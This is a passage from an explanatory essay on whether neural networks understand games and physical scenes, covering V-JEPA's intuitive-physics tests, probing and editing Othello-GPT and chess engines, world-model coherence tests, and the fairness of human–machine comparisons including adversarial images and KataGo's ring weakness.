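Researchers can use the same method on a network that predicts video. *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data* (2025) explains that the network gets a surprise score for each frame, based on how far its prediction was from what happened. With V-JEPA, a video network made by Meta, the score is roughly

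surprise(t) = ‖ẑ(t) − z(t)‖

Here z(t) is the list of numbers the network uses to represent the video at time t, and ẑ(t) is its prediction of that list from earlier frames. The network passes if its surprise is higher for the impossible video than for the matching possible one, so random guessing would score 50% on average.

For example, a ball rolls behind a screen, and the screen drops. The ball is still there in the possible video but has vanished in the impossible one. A network that only predicts more of what was visible a moment ago will predict an empty floor, so it will fail because its prediction error is higher for the possible video. To pass, it has to retain some information about the ball while the ball is hidden. The two videos differ only in whether the ball is there when the screen drops, so odd colours or shapes can't decide the result.

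V-JEPA learned by watching ordinary videos with parts hidden and predicting its own representation of the hidden parts instead of their exact pixels. The choice matters because much of what changes in a video, such as the flicker of leaves, is unpredictable and irrelevant. *IntPhys* (2018), an early benchmark of this kind, found that predicting the outlines of objects worked better than predicting pixels. In 2025 Quentin Garrido and colleagues reported that V-JEPA, which had not been told what an object was or trained on the benchmark, chose correctly in 98% of its pairs, while networks that predicted pixels scored close to chance.

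That is strong evidence that a network can learn from video alone that objects persist, at least in simple scenes. The result did not hold in harder scenes. *IntPhys 2* (2025) tests four principles: objects don't vanish, don't change their features, move along continuous paths, and don't pass through each other. Its scenes have realistic shadows, natural obstacles, and sometimes a moving camera. People were almost perfect, but most models, including some of the best at the time, did no better than chance.

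A moving camera makes the task much harder because everything in the picture shifts. The network then has to separate the movement of objects from the camera's, which is similar to keeping track of a room's layout while walking through it. V-JEPA's success on the older test may have depended on scenes where anything that moved in the picture was really moving.

In the study that explains the surprise score, researchers trained V-JEPA on recordings from cameras worn by young children, to bring its experience closer to a child's. Its results on IntPhys 2 did not improve significantly, but the recordings amounted to a tiny fraction of the usual training data, so different training videos might still help. Children also push, drop and grab things, while V-JEPA was trained only on video. No IntPhys 2 results seem to have been published for the models of late 2026. Scores on other spatial tests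 have risen considerably, so the chance-level figures of 2025 may not hold for these models.

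## What is represented inside game-playing networks?

A network that gives a wrong answer may still contain the information needed for the right one, so researchers also examine its internal activity. Board games suit this work because a simple program can calculate exactly what a correct representation of the position should contain. The most closely studied case is a small network that learned Othello from lists of moves, with no board as input.

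Othello players take turns placing black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board. Each new disc must trap at least one enemy disc in a straight line between itself and another disc of its own colour, and the trapped discs then change colour. A disc can change colour many times, so you can't read who holds which square directly from a list of moves.

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained Othello-GPT, an eight-layer transformer, on 20 million Othello games made up of random legal moves. It received each game as a sequence of symbols, one for each square played, and learned to predict the next symbol. The input did not indicate that C4 is next to B4 or that there were two colours of disc.

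The network's top prediction was an illegal move 93% of the time before training and only 0.01% of the time after. To check whether it had memorised games, the team trained another copy without any games that began with one of the four possible opening moves, which removed a quarter of all possible games. The copy still predicted illegal moves only 0.02% of the time.

### Reading the board with a probe

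When Othello-GPT has processed part of a game, each layer holds a list of 512 numbers for the latest move. The researchers saved these lists for many positions, together with the true boards. They trained a probe to predict from the numbers whether each square was black, white or empty, and tested it on positions it had not seen. This training did not change Othello-GPT.

For each possible answer, the simplest probe calculates a weighted sum of the 512 numbers, then picks the answer with the highest sum. It got at least 20% of the squares wrong, while a probe with one extra layer got 1.7% wrong.

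A flexible probe might compute part of the board itself, since even an untrained network passes on some information about the moves. To test this, the team trained the same probe on an untrained copy of the network, where the probe's error rate was at least 25%. Most of the information must therefore have come from what the original network had learned.

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, discovered why the simplest probe had failed. Othello-GPT records whether a disc belongs to the player whose turn it is, instead of whether it is black or white. Let m be +1 for that player's discs and −1 for the opponent's, and let t be +1 when Black is to move and −1 when White is. With +1 for black and −1 for white, a disc's colour is then

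colour = m · t

A disc's colour depends on whether it belongs to the player to move and on which player that is. If each of these is coded as 1 or −1, the colour is their product. No weighted sum of the two equals that product in all four cases, so a simple probe can't recover the colour from them. When Nanda and colleagues used the simplest probe to classify squares as "mine", "yours" or "empty" rather than by colour, it got up to 99.6% of them right. Recording the board this way also simplifies the network's task, because the same rule about trapping discs works for both players.

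The result holds for more than one network design. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, tested seven language models on Othello and found that they also learned the layout of the board, with up to 99% accuracy.

### Changing the board inside the network

The network might still never use the board that the probe decodes. To test this, Li and colleagues changed the network's activity so that the probe decoded a different board, then checked whether the predicted moves changed to match.

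If a network uses its internal board, editing a disc on that board should change which moves the network treats as legal. For example, in Othello's starting position, Black has discs on D4 and E5, and White has discs on D5 and E4, where the letters stand for rows. Black can move to C5, D6, E3 or F4. If someone changes the disc on D5 to black on the internal board, the network should treat C5 and D6 as illegal, because they would no longer trap a white disc, and F3 as legal, because it would trap E4 against D5. The real tests used positions from later in the game.

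Li and colleagues edited the network's numbers, x, in small steps:

x′ = x − α · ∂L/∂x

L measures how far the probe's reading is from the board the researchers want, and α sets the size of each step. The researchers repeated the edit in later layers because those layers also receive information from before the change. They then compared the network's top predictions with the legal moves on the edited board, counting illegal moves among the predictions and legal moves missing from them.

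Across 1,000 positions, Othello-GPT made an average of 0.12 errors per position, compared with 2.68 for a network that ignored the edit. When the team created boards that no legal game can reach, Othello-GPT averaged 0.06 errors, compared with 2.59. It could not have memorized the right moves for those boards, so it must have applied something like the rules to whatever board its activity represented.

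Nanda and colleagues did equally well with a simpler edit. They added a fixed list of numbers from their probe to shift the network's representation of a square towards "mine", "yours" or "empty". Even when they removed a disc this way, the network made only 0.02 errors per position on average.

These experiments are the best evidence that a network can develop a world model without anyone building one in. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) treats Othello-GPT as an example of a model that tracks a changing situation. But Othello-GPT learned only to make legal moves, not to choose winning ones.

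### Chess concepts in AlphaZero

AlphaZero learned to win at chess by playing only against itself, so people did not supply any of the chess concepts in its network. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* used simple probes to test for many such concepts at every stage of the network and at many points in training. The concepts ranged from whether a player has a passed pawn, which no enemy pawn can block or capture as it advances, to how freely the pieces can move and how good the position is overall.

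The researchers compared probes of the network's inner layers with probes of its input, because a simple probe can calculate some concepts from the input alone. One example is material, the total value of each side's pieces, which is a weighted sum of the pieces on the board. The probes read many concepts more accurately from the inner layers than from the input, so the network had evidently computed them at least in part. The match with human concepts was still incomplete.

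Many concepts became readable in the network at about the same time, early in training, when AlphaZero's choice of moves was also changing fast. A second training run followed nearly the same course. The team also tried to predict the network's value estimates from the human concepts. Material was the most important predictor at first, and king safety and mobility became important only much later. Chess teachers will recognize this order, but AlphaZero's development did not repeat the history of human play.

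The team acknowledged that its probes could establish only a correlation. The probes did not show whether AlphaZero would play differently if someone changed its internal record of king safety.

### Looking ahead without a tree search

Chess also provides causal evidence, from a network that seems to plan. Leela Chess Zero is an AlphaZero-style engine that normally uses tree search, but its policy network plays well without it, with a rating above 2600 on the website Lichess. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) investigated whether this network looks ahead internally.

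Researchers collected about 22,500 chess puzzles that Leela's network solved and a weaker version did not. In one, White moves a knight to g6, a black pawn captures it, and White's rook gives checkmate on h4. Counting both players' moves, the checkmate is the third move.

Leela's network is a transformer that keeps a separate list of numbers for each of the 64 squares. The team also ran it on a copy of the board with a small change on h6 that affected which move was best. They then ran the original puzzle again, but replaced the numbers for one square in one layer with those from the altered board, a technique called activation patching. If the numbers for h4 carry information about the coming checkmate, replacing them should lower the probability the network gives to the knight move, even though h4 itself is the same on both boards.

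The team measured confidence in log odds, log(p / (1 − p)), where p is the probability of the right move. Replacing the numbers for the third move's square in layer 10 lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average. For a move that had a probability of 50%, this means a fall to

p = 1 / (1 + e^1.88) ≈ 0.13

One would expect the altered square and the square of the first move to matter anyway. Even the most influential of the other 61 squares in each puzzle lowered the log odds by an average of only 0.55, which would reduce a probability of 50% to about 37%.

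The team also found a path for this information. In one attention operation, they set to zero the single weight that carries information from the third move's square to the first move's. Removing this one number, out of about 1.5 million, lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles. Removing the other 4,095 weights in the same operation had much less effect. A probe could also read off the third move with 92% accuracy.

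So the network looks ahead to its own later moves, at least in tactical puzzles like these. Jenner and colleagues chose positions where look-ahead was likely, and they don't claim that Leela uses it in every position.

Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found traces of the fifth and seventh moves, the player's third and fourth. The seventh was hard to read, though easier than in a random network. In 609 puzzles with two promising lines, disturbing the squares that mattered for one line often made the network switch to the other. The effects varied a lot with the type of position, for example with whether the opponent's reply captured the piece that had just moved. Probes also found information about the opponent's replies, but patching the squares where those replies landed had little direct effect when the player's moves landed on different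 squares.

Leela can also find the right move and then not play it. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) examines which move the network would choose if it stopped after each layer. In 8,648 difficult puzzles, a middle layer chose the winning move but the network's final output was a different move. Nearly half of these puzzles led to checkmate. Signs of look-ahead were still present, so the planning had not broken down.

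In 87% of these puzzles the winning line involved a sacrifice, but the network usually played a quiet move. Its later layers seemed to favour safe positions, and when the researchers pushed its activity away from this preference, it solved 71.7% of the puzzles. That figure may overstate how often caution was the cause, because a general push towards aggression would probably help with such puzzles anyway. But in 97% of cases, the network gave a higher winning chance to the position after the correct move than to the one after its own choice, so its answers to these puzzles make it look less competent than it is.

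### One general method or many local rules?

A network can also arrive at a correct board in a way that no person would. People following a game of Othello update the board after each move. Nanda and colleagues point out that Othello-GPT can't do this because it would need a layer for each move. The network has eight layers, and a game can have 60 moves.

In 2024 another team examined what Othello-GPT does instead. One unit in the second layer responds when a player has just moved to A4 and there are already discs on B4 and C4, and it shifts the network's record of B4, C4 and D4 towards "yours". The unit doesn't respond to the same pattern elsewhere on the board. It also makes mistakes, which later layers have to correct. Hundreds of other units each recognise a few of the arrangements that make one particular move legal. The team's best guess was that Othello-GPT combines very many local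 rules like these, though they could not rule out that it also has a more general method.

Nanda and colleagues found that, from about the middle of a game, the network often settles on the legal moves in an earlier layer than the one where the probe can read the whole board correctly, so in those cases it can't have derived the moves from the complete board. Yet editing its internal board representation still changed its moves late in the game, with an average of 0.11 errors, so it apparently uses the board together with quicker rules.

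Local rules can together produce a correct board in nearly every position, and Othello-GPT's very low error rate suggests that they do. But they aren't guaranteed to give the right result for patterns that were rare in training, which may also be why KataGo has trouble with large rings of stones.

### Same position, different route

Different orders of moves can lead to the same position, and a player with a proper model of the game will treat that position the same way each time. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, based two tests on this idea. The first checks whether a network allows the same continuations after two sequences of moves that reach the same position. The second uses sequences that reach different positions and checks whether the network recognises continuations that are possible from only one of them.

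They argue that counting legal moves is not enough, using the example of a game in which players drop discs into seven columns that each hold 1,000 discs. A move is legal unless the column is full, so a program that chooses columns at random, with no information about the board, would still make a legal move in more than 99% of positions.

In their main experiment, they trained transformers on lists of directions for taxi journeys in Manhattan, such as "north, east, east". They then tested these transformers and two versions of Othello-GPT, one trained on random games and the other on championship games between people. In the table, the first two figures for each Othello network come from Li and colleagues.

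| Network's training data | Legal next step | Probe accuracy | Same situation, same continuations | Different situations told apart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest taxi routes | about 100% | 91% | 10% | 20% |
| Random walks through Manhattan | about 100% | 99% | 50% | 100% |
| Othello championship games | 95% | 91% | 0% | 27% |
| Random Othello games | over 99.9% | 98% | 98% | 100% |

The network trained on shortest routes found the shortest route 97% of the time. But when the researchers replaced 10% of its turns with the legal turn to which it gave the lowest probability, only 6% of its routes were still valid. Almost all of the routes from the network trained on random walks were still valid after the same change. The two Othello networks differed in the same way when the researchers replaced 10% of their moves with random legal ones. The championship network finished 5% of games without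 an illegal move, and the other network finished 97%.

Li's and Nanda's best results come from the version of Othello-GPT trained on random games, so these tests support the claim that this version has a world model. They also suggest why the version trained on championship games doesn't. Good players avoid most legal moves, so a network can predict their games without learning what happens after a bad move. Self-play programs may have a similar gap in their knowledge.

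The continuation test is strict. It samples 30 continuations of one sequence and fails the network if it rejects any step of any of them after the other sequence. With 20 steps per continuation, a network that is consistent on 99.9% of steps would pass only about 55% of the time (0.999^600). The random-walk network's 50% score could therefore reflect rare errors. To check this, the researchers drew the street map implied by that network's routes. It contained streets that crossed over others and ran in impossible directions. When they added random errors to correct routes at the same rate, the resulting map was much closer to the real one.

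Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested whether networks can apply what they learned to new tasks. They trained each network further on small sets of examples in which the right answer depended only on the true situation, then looked at how it answered in other cases. The Othello networks tended to treat boards alike if they allowed the same legal next moves, even when the discs were in different places. This is a natural result of training only to predict moves, but it limits how well the networks can use what they learned for other tasks.

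### Passing the probe and breaking the rules

The championship network and the taxi network for shortest routes both scored well with a probe and badly on coherence, partly because the two tests measure different things. A probe's accuracy is an average over squares and mostly ordinary positions. A probe that gets each square right 99% of the time, with independent errors, gets all 64 right only 0.99^64, or about 53%, of the time. Whether a move is legal may depend on one of the squares it got wrong.

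A network may also not use the information the probe reads. Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, found signs of this in 24 networks they trained on lists of chess moves. The networks with the most training data made legal moves at least 99.75% of the time on ordinary games. The researchers then had an adversary play White against each one. On every turn, the adversary chose the legal move that made the network give the highest probability to an illegal reply.

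The adversary forced most of the 24 networks into an illegal move in nearly every game. Two networks trained to predict the moves people played in 16 million games did much better, and the adversary beat the standard one in just under 40% of games. Two others, trained on the same games to give every legal move equal probability, lost most of their games even to an opponent that moved at random. When each side first made 30 random moves, the adversary's success rate against the standard network rose to 86%. Like the championship version of Othello-GPT, this network was much less reliable outside the kind of game it had learned from.

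Balogh and Jelasity also tried an adversary that steered towards positions where the probe misread the board. This should have been a good way to force errors if the network chose its moves from the board that the probe read, but it worked poorly. In the networks trained on the most data, over 80% of the illegal moves that the adversary did cause were also illegal on the probe's board, so the networks made these mistakes even though the information needed to avoid them was there.

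They placed their probes at the last layer, where a network may have finished using the board. Unlike Li and colleagues, they did not edit the network's record of the board in earlier layers, so their results don't show whether the network uses such a record to choose its moves. A successful probe can't settle that question, and evidence from editing Othello-GPT doesn't automatically apply to a chess network.

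### Can people learn what the networks know?

If a network has useful concepts that people lack, people might be able to learn them. In a study published in 2025, Lisa Schut and colleagues looked for such concepts in AlphaZero's internal activity. They kept those that a weaker version of the network could learn from examples. They then showed positions illustrating these concepts, with AlphaZero's moves, to four grandmasters. All four did better afterwards on new positions of the same kind. Four players are too few to say how much such teaching helps, but the result suggests that some of AlphaZero's knowledge can be useful for more than choosing its own moves.

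Grandmasters had to work out the idea behind each position for themselves. In *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs*, Press and Golubev (2026) tried to put such ideas into words using language models. A model proposes a motif, such as having a dangerous passed pawn, and writes a short program that tests whether a position has it. The researchers keep the motif if it is more common in winning positions than in losing ones. To explain why an engine prefers one move to another, they pick motifs that tend to appear after the better move but not after the weaker one.

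The researchers scored explanations on positions the model had not seen, including some very similar ones where the advantage had disappeared, because a motif like "Black has a pawn on d6" might fit the first few examples by accident and then fail. Claude Fable 5 averaged 3.1% when simply asked for motifs and 29.6% with the researchers' method. Fifteen titled chess players preferred the method's explanations to the simpler ones in 60% of their choices, though the margin of error includes an even split. The method also found useful motifs in Go. But it describes what good positions have in common and does not look inside the engine, so the engine may prefer a move for different reasons.

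Professional Go players have had ten years to learn from programs by studying their moves. In *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026) examined professional games from 1980 to 2026 for signs of this. They measured how strongly the unsettled parts of a board depend on one another. They added a stone at random and used KataGo's estimates of who would own each point to see which groups and contested areas changed together. Their measure of tension, the largest eigenvalue of the table of these links, grows when many areas depend on one another. If every link has strength 1, two connected areas have a tension of 1, and three areas all connected to each other have a tension of 2.

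Tension in professional games was fairly steady until 2007, began to rise after 2008, peaked between 2016 and 2019, and has stayed above its earlier level. Modern professionals leave more fights unresolved and are now close to Leela Zero on this measure. Since the rise began years before AlphaGo, neural networks can't be the whole explanation. Weaker programs were already improving then, but the study can't separate their influence from other changes in how professionals trained. It also doesn't show that players understand what the networks do, since players may have copied successful moves. People still make more errors as unresolved fights accumulate, but the strongest programs make hardly any more.

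### Life and death in Go

No one has shown a result for Go comparable to Li and Nanda's for Othello. Nobody has yet edited the layer 26 activity in KataGo that distinguishes closed rings from broken ones. Probes can decode the outcome of ladders, but they don't show how a network computes it. No study from 2026 appears to fully explain how a Go network determines whether a group is alive.

One difficulty is that whether a Go group will live often depends on a long fight that hasn't happened yet. The usual source of answers is a program like KataGo, and a probe trained on KataGo's answers would also learn its mistakes about rings. Othello is easier to study because a short program can work out the colour of every disc, which gives researchers an exact answer to train a probe on and a clear prediction for each edit. In Go, researchers could avoid KataGo's mistakes by building positions where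 the outcome is certain, as Wu did when he chose sets of rings with different numbers of liberties. They would then need to find where the network records liberties and eyes, edit those records, and check whether its evaluation of the group changes as the rules require.

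## Do humans pass the same tests?

When KataGo loses a ring of stones or the Pong agent misses a ball, it looks like a failure of understanding, partly because a person would not make that mistake. But people rarely take these tests under the same conditions as networks. Firestone (2020) argues in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* that a machine may fail because of the test conditions, even if it has the underlying capacity.

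The distinction between performance and competence comes from Noam Chomsky's linguistics. English speakers who know the grammar still sometimes say "swimmed" by accident, or get lost in a sentence with too many nested clauses. If they can't follow a sentence in Mandarin, however, they lack the knowledge itself. Psychologists have to make the same distinction with babies. Babies look longer at a puppet show in which an object floats in mid-air, so they evidently expect it to fall, and they drop their own toys because they lack control of their hands, not because they know nothing about gravity.

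Removing an obstacle can also confirm a difference in ability. Chimpanzees that grow up among people don't learn to speak, but this might only be because of their vocal tracts. Researchers therefore raised a chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky, in a human family and taught him sign language. He learned some words and short phrases but did not learn its grammar.

### What a fair comparison requires

Researchers can make a comparison fairer by giving the machine a human limitation, such as blurred vision away from the centre of a picture. They can also restrict people as the machine is restricted, for example by making them choose from a fixed list of labels. Sometimes fairness requires different materials for each, just as psychologists who study rewards give children stickers and adults money.

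An apparent difference between how people and networks see can come from how the test images were chosen. People can recognise an object from a small patch of a photograph, but their accuracy collapses when the patch shrinks below a certain size. Researchers chose such patches by testing people, and networks' accuracy on them declined gradually, which seemed to show that networks recognise objects in a fundamentally different way. In *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines*, Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2021) used patches chosen by testing a network, and that network's accuracy collapsed too.

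A difference that remains after such adjustments is better evidence. Firestone's example is judging whether two shapes are the same. Nine convolutional networks performed at chance or only slightly above it, although they could learn whether two shapes touched or one enclosed the other. People and networks had the same two possible answers, and sharper eyesight didn't explain the gap. On one of these problems, people needed six examples, while the best network was not clearly above chance after a million. Funke and colleagues later got a standard network to learn such problems, but Firestone calls the method inefficient brute force. So the remaining difference is how many examples people and networks need.

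Several other gaps shrink or disappear under more equal conditions. People lose their advantage at recognizing objects in odd poses when they get only a brief look, though they still make different mistakes from the networks, which suggests that they use a different method. GPT-6 Astra gets an almost perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 when it can keep its earlier reasoning. Claude 3.5 Sonnet nearly matches people at remembering the order of lit blocks when it gets text instead of pictures. But text didn't help Claude judge a direction after a walk, so that gap remained, at least for a model from 2024. The altered Atari games are harder to classify because people could keep learning while they played and the networks could not.

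The problem also occurs outside vision. *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines* cites work by Hu and Frank showing that a task's extra demands can hide what a model can do.

### An idealised human

Buckner (2021) argues in *Black Boxes or Unflattering Mirrors?* that comparisons also go wrong when people judge other minds by an exaggerated picture of human abilities, a habit he calls "anthropofabulation".

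Critics often complain that networks need far too much data. By Buckner's figures, AlphaGo played over 100 million games against itself, while Lee Sedol can't have played more than 50,000 in his life. Buckner replies that we undercount human experience. Human vision takes in roughly ten to twelve images per second, so a baby who plays with a new toy for ten minutes gets 6,000 to 7,200 views of it, where we might count one example. The brain also replays experiences during sleep, so he thinks it fair to count tens of thousands of examples.

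This accounting helps more with toys than with Go. Even if Lee had replayed every game in his head a hundred times, his total would be five million games, a twentieth of AlphaGo's.

Critics also complain that networks chase the score and miss the point of a game, as the Kangaroo agents did when they stayed at the bottom of the screen punching monkeys. Buckner points out that people do this too. Some players of *Fallout 4* spent twelve hours building and dismantling tens of thousands of copper statues because each one earned them a few experience points. Nobody concludes that these players misunderstood the game, so chasing points isn't enough to show that a network did. However, the players could return to the story whenever they liked, while the Kangaroo agents had never learned to climb.

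### Altered pictures that sway people

Adversarial examples seem to separate people from networks most clearly, since people usually can't see the changes that fool a network. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, tested whether such changes could also affect people. Nobody can calculate an attack on a human brain directly, so they designed the changes to fool ten convolutional networks at once, each with an added layer that blurs a picture towards its edges, as the eye does. The changes, of up to 32 brightness steps out of 255, were visible, but people with enough time still named the objects correctly.

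In the experiment, 38 people saw each picture for about 0.07 seconds, followed by flashes of random patterns, and chose between two labels such as "cat" and "dog". Any added noise might make a picture harder to recognise, so the team also tested the same changes upside down, a version that hardly affects networks. Of the 35 people who sorted cats and dogs, 22 were less accurate when the changes were the right way up than when they were upside down.

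In another condition, neither label was right. For example, people saw an image of an aeroplane altered towards "dog" and had to answer "cat" or "dog". They chose the targeted animal more often than chance, which noise alone can't explain.

*Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) reports what appears to be the same experiment. The attack raised people's error rate by 4 to 9 percentage points compared with the upside-down version, or about two thirds of a standard deviation.

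Follow-up experiments used smaller changes and no time limit. In one, 389 people compared two copies of the same photograph, such as an omelette, one altered towards "cat" and the other towards "truck". They were asked either which copy looked more like a cat or which looked more like a truck. When no brightness value had changed by more than two steps, people chose the copy altered towards the category they were asked about 52% of the time. A network that had not been used to design the changes did so 85.3% of the time.

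Chance is 50%, so the effect was 2 percentage points on people and 35 on the network. Even if some people guessed without looking carefully, that can't explain the gap, because a person as sensitive as the network would have to guess on 94% of trials to score 52%. People are evidently sensitive to some of the same patterns as networks, but much less so, and they still know that the picture shows an omelette.

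People may also have had an easier test, because the attack was designed for networks and affected people only incidentally. In 2020 another team fitted a network to recordings from face-selective neurons in monkeys and used it to alter pictures. Both monkeys and people responded as the network predicted, though the changes were easy to see. Better models of the brain might make attacks on people stronger.

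### Guessing what the network saw

Networks also confidently label pictures that look meaningless, for example calling an orange-yellow blob a bagel. Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, suspected that this happens partly because networks have a limited choice of labels and can't answer "a blob". They showed 200 people 48 such pictures, each with the network's label and a random one from another picture, and asked which the network had chosen. People picked the network's label 74% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

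When people could choose from all 48 labels, 88% of them agreed with the network more often than chance. That sounds like strong agreement, but Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, showed that it isn't. Someone who guesses on every picture will match the network once on average. The original analysis counted anyone with two or more matches, plus half of those with exactly one. By that measure, the share of blindfolded people who would agree with the network is about

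0.26 + 0.37/2 ≈ 45%

On average, people actually matched the network's label on 10% of the pictures, compared with 2% for guessing.

Dujmović and colleagues also tested people with more plausible alternative labels. A network had labelled a glowing orange curve a volcano with more than 99% confidence, so they offered people "volcano", "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp". Across ten pictures with four such labels each, people agreed with the network 28.5% of the time, barely more than the 25% expected from guessing. With random alternatives, they agreed 49.8% of the time. People can often see a feature that the network may have responded to, such as the orange curve, but the same feature fits several objects, and people lack the network's confidence in one of them.

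### Does agreement show that networks see as people do?

Brain-Score, one of the larger-scale benchmarks, rates networks by how well they match human answers and primate brain activity. Firestone objects that a small child would probably get a low score for behaviour despite having a human brain.

In 2023 Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues argued that a network's high score at predicting brain activity isn't good evidence that it sees as humans do. Shape and texture usually go together in photographs, so a network that relies on texture could predict the activity of a brain that relies on shape. They wanted researchers to use experiments that change one feature at a time, as psychologists do, and argued that networks explain very few results from such experiments.

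Simple agreement between answers has a similar problem. If a person and a network are each right about 90% of pictures and their mistakes are unrelated, they will give matching verdicts, both right or both wrong, on

0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82%

of them. It is therefore more informative to check whether they find the same pictures difficult. Athreya and Malladi's 2026 study did this with silhouettes, and most of the models that were more accurate than people failed to match them in this respect.

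Dozens of researchers published replies to Bowers. James DiCarlo and colleagues defended benchmarks as a way to compare many models on the same data, and valued models that can make a prediction for any picture. Others saw networks as a way to express hypotheses, so when one network fails, researchers should reject it and try another. These are good reasons to keep using networks to study vision, but they don't answer the narrower objection that a network can score well by using different cues than people do.

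### Expert blind spots in chess

People also have blind spots in games they know well. In 2008 Merim Bilalić, Peter McLeod and Fernand Gobet gave strong chess players a position with two ways to win. One was a famous five-move pattern called smothered mate, in which a knight checkmates a king hemmed in by its own pieces. The other was less familiar but took only three moves. The players were supposed to find the shortest win, but many saw the smothered mate and never found the three-move win.

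The researchers also used a nearly identical position in which the smothered mate didn't work. Players of the same strength found the three-move win much more easily there, so the familiar idea had been getting in the way. It lowered experts' performance to about the level of players three standard deviations weaker, or about 600 points lower on the usual rating scale. A player rated that much lower would expect to score only about 3% in a match. In a related experiment, players said they were looking for a better solution, but their eyes kept returning to the squares that mattered for the one they had already found.

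This resembles KataGo's trouble with rings, because in both cases a small change to the position removes the error. But the smothered mate that the chess players chose still wins, only two moves later, whereas KataGo lost the game through its mistake. Stronger players were also less prone to the effect, while KataGo could still choose a losing move after searching for a billion visits.

### Was KataGo's test fair?

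Nobody appears to have attacked a human Go player the way Wang and colleagues attacked KataGo. Their adversary program played a vast number of games against fixed copies of KataGo, which could not remember its losses or learn from them. A commenter on *There are probably no superhuman Go AIs* compared this to training a program on millions of responses from a simulation of the chess champion Magnus Carlsen. The commenter doubted that a person who won using a method the program found would really have beaten Carlsen.

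The post's author replied that chess players already prepare with computers and books, and their wins still count. A person can't memorise a huge tree of moves, so the computer would have to supply an idea that the person could adapt during the game, as a human trainer does. The author also expected that only another top player could exploit any weakness the program found in Carlsen. The dispute depends largely on this prediction, which nobody has tested.

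The objection is correct that the adversary's wins reveal a weakness in KataGo but don't show that people have none. The adversary's two losses to a novice don't show this either. It chose its moves as if it were playing KataGo, and when it did the same against Leela Zero, it won only 6.1% of its games. If it beat novices equally often, it would still lose both games 88% of the time (0.94²).

But the unusual conditions don't explain everything. Once Pelrine had learned the attack, he could use it against a new bot without training against that bot first. Even after nine rounds of retraining, KataGo lost many games to a new adversary. This doesn't fully match a human player's situation, because that adversary again trained against a version of KataGo that had stopped learning.

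The usual reply to the objection is that people see the danger to a ring at once, or after losing one, and can explain it to a novice. People have had little practice with such positions either. But the reply rests mainly on the judgement of experienced players, such as those on Tseng's team, and nobody seems to have counted how many losses a typical player needs before seeing the danger.

Buckner would add that people's explanations are often unreliable. In one kind of experiment, researchers secretly swap the option a person chose for another, and most people readily explain why they chose the one they were given. However, a novice can test an expert's advice to count a ring's liberties and defend before they run out. The advice is good if it saves the stones, whether or not it describes how the expert thinks.

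### Learning from one example

A chess player who could no longer form new memories might fall into the same trap every day and still understand chess. So learning from one example is not necessary for understanding, though it can be evidence of it. A Go player who knows that every liberty counts once can lose a single ring-shaped group, work out what went wrong, and apply this to rings of any shape. A player who has only learned separate cases would need examples of each kind of ring, and KataGo's retraining looked more like this second way of learning.

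KataGo's slow learning might also be due to its training method, which changes the network's numbers only slightly at a time to preserve what it already does well. Even a network close to the right concept might then need many examples. Critics of neural networks often mention that people can copy an unfamiliar written character after seeing it once, but Buckner replies that they have had years of practice with other characters. By that standard KataGo was also well prepared, because it had practiced on tens of millions of games.

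A network can also learn from an example without changing its adjustable numbers. GPT-6 Astra's numbers stay fixed while it plays an ARC-AGI-3 game, but it works out the rules and writes them down for later use. KataGo has nowhere to record such a lesson, so falling for the same trap in game after game is weak evidence about whether it understands Go. Its losses to new ring attacks after retraining are better evidence.

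## Can a system play well without understanding the game?

KataGo's losses to new ring attacks are evidence that it lacks something, but whether that is understanding depends partly on what understanding is. Philosophers were arguing about that decades before these attacks, often using a chess program as their example. Some of their arguments imply that KataGo doesn't understand even the games it wins.

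### Block's lookup table

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that converses by typing. Its programmers have listed every possible conversation of up to an hour in which one side's replies make sense. At each turn, the machine finds the listed conversations that begin with everything typed so far, picks one at random and types its next line. It would reply as sensibly as a person whatever anyone typed, but Block thought it had "the intelligence of a toaster" because its programmers had worked out every reply in advance.

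He also gave a chess example in which Jones plays two grandmasters at once, with Black against one and White against the other. Jones copies the first grandmaster's opening move onto the second board, copies the reply back to the first, and continues this way. His moves are brilliant, but they aren't evidence of his own ability.

Block considered the objection that the conversation machine could never exist, because by one estimate it would need 10^1500 conversations, more than the number of particles in the universe. He replied that the machine only has to be logically possible, because he was attacking a claim about what intelligence means. This defence is fair, but it limits what the example can tell us about real programs. A similar machine for Go would need a move for each of about 2 × 10^170 legal positions. KataGo's 57 million training games, at about 150 moves each, contain fewer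 than 10^10 positions, so KataGo can't be looking up its moves in a list.

A lookup table with a correct move for every position would never lose a ring of stones that could be saved. KataGo loses such rings because it applies what it has learned to positions it has never seen, and sometimes applies it wrongly. These losses are therefore evidence that it is not a lookup table.

Block thought that a machine with general ways of learning and solving problems would have intelligence of its own, rather than merely repeating its programmers' thoughts. He wanted a certain "richness" of processing, but admitted that he couldn't say much about what that was. The ring alone therefore doesn't settle whether KataGo meets his standard, though finding that KataGo mostly retrieves stored answers would count against it.

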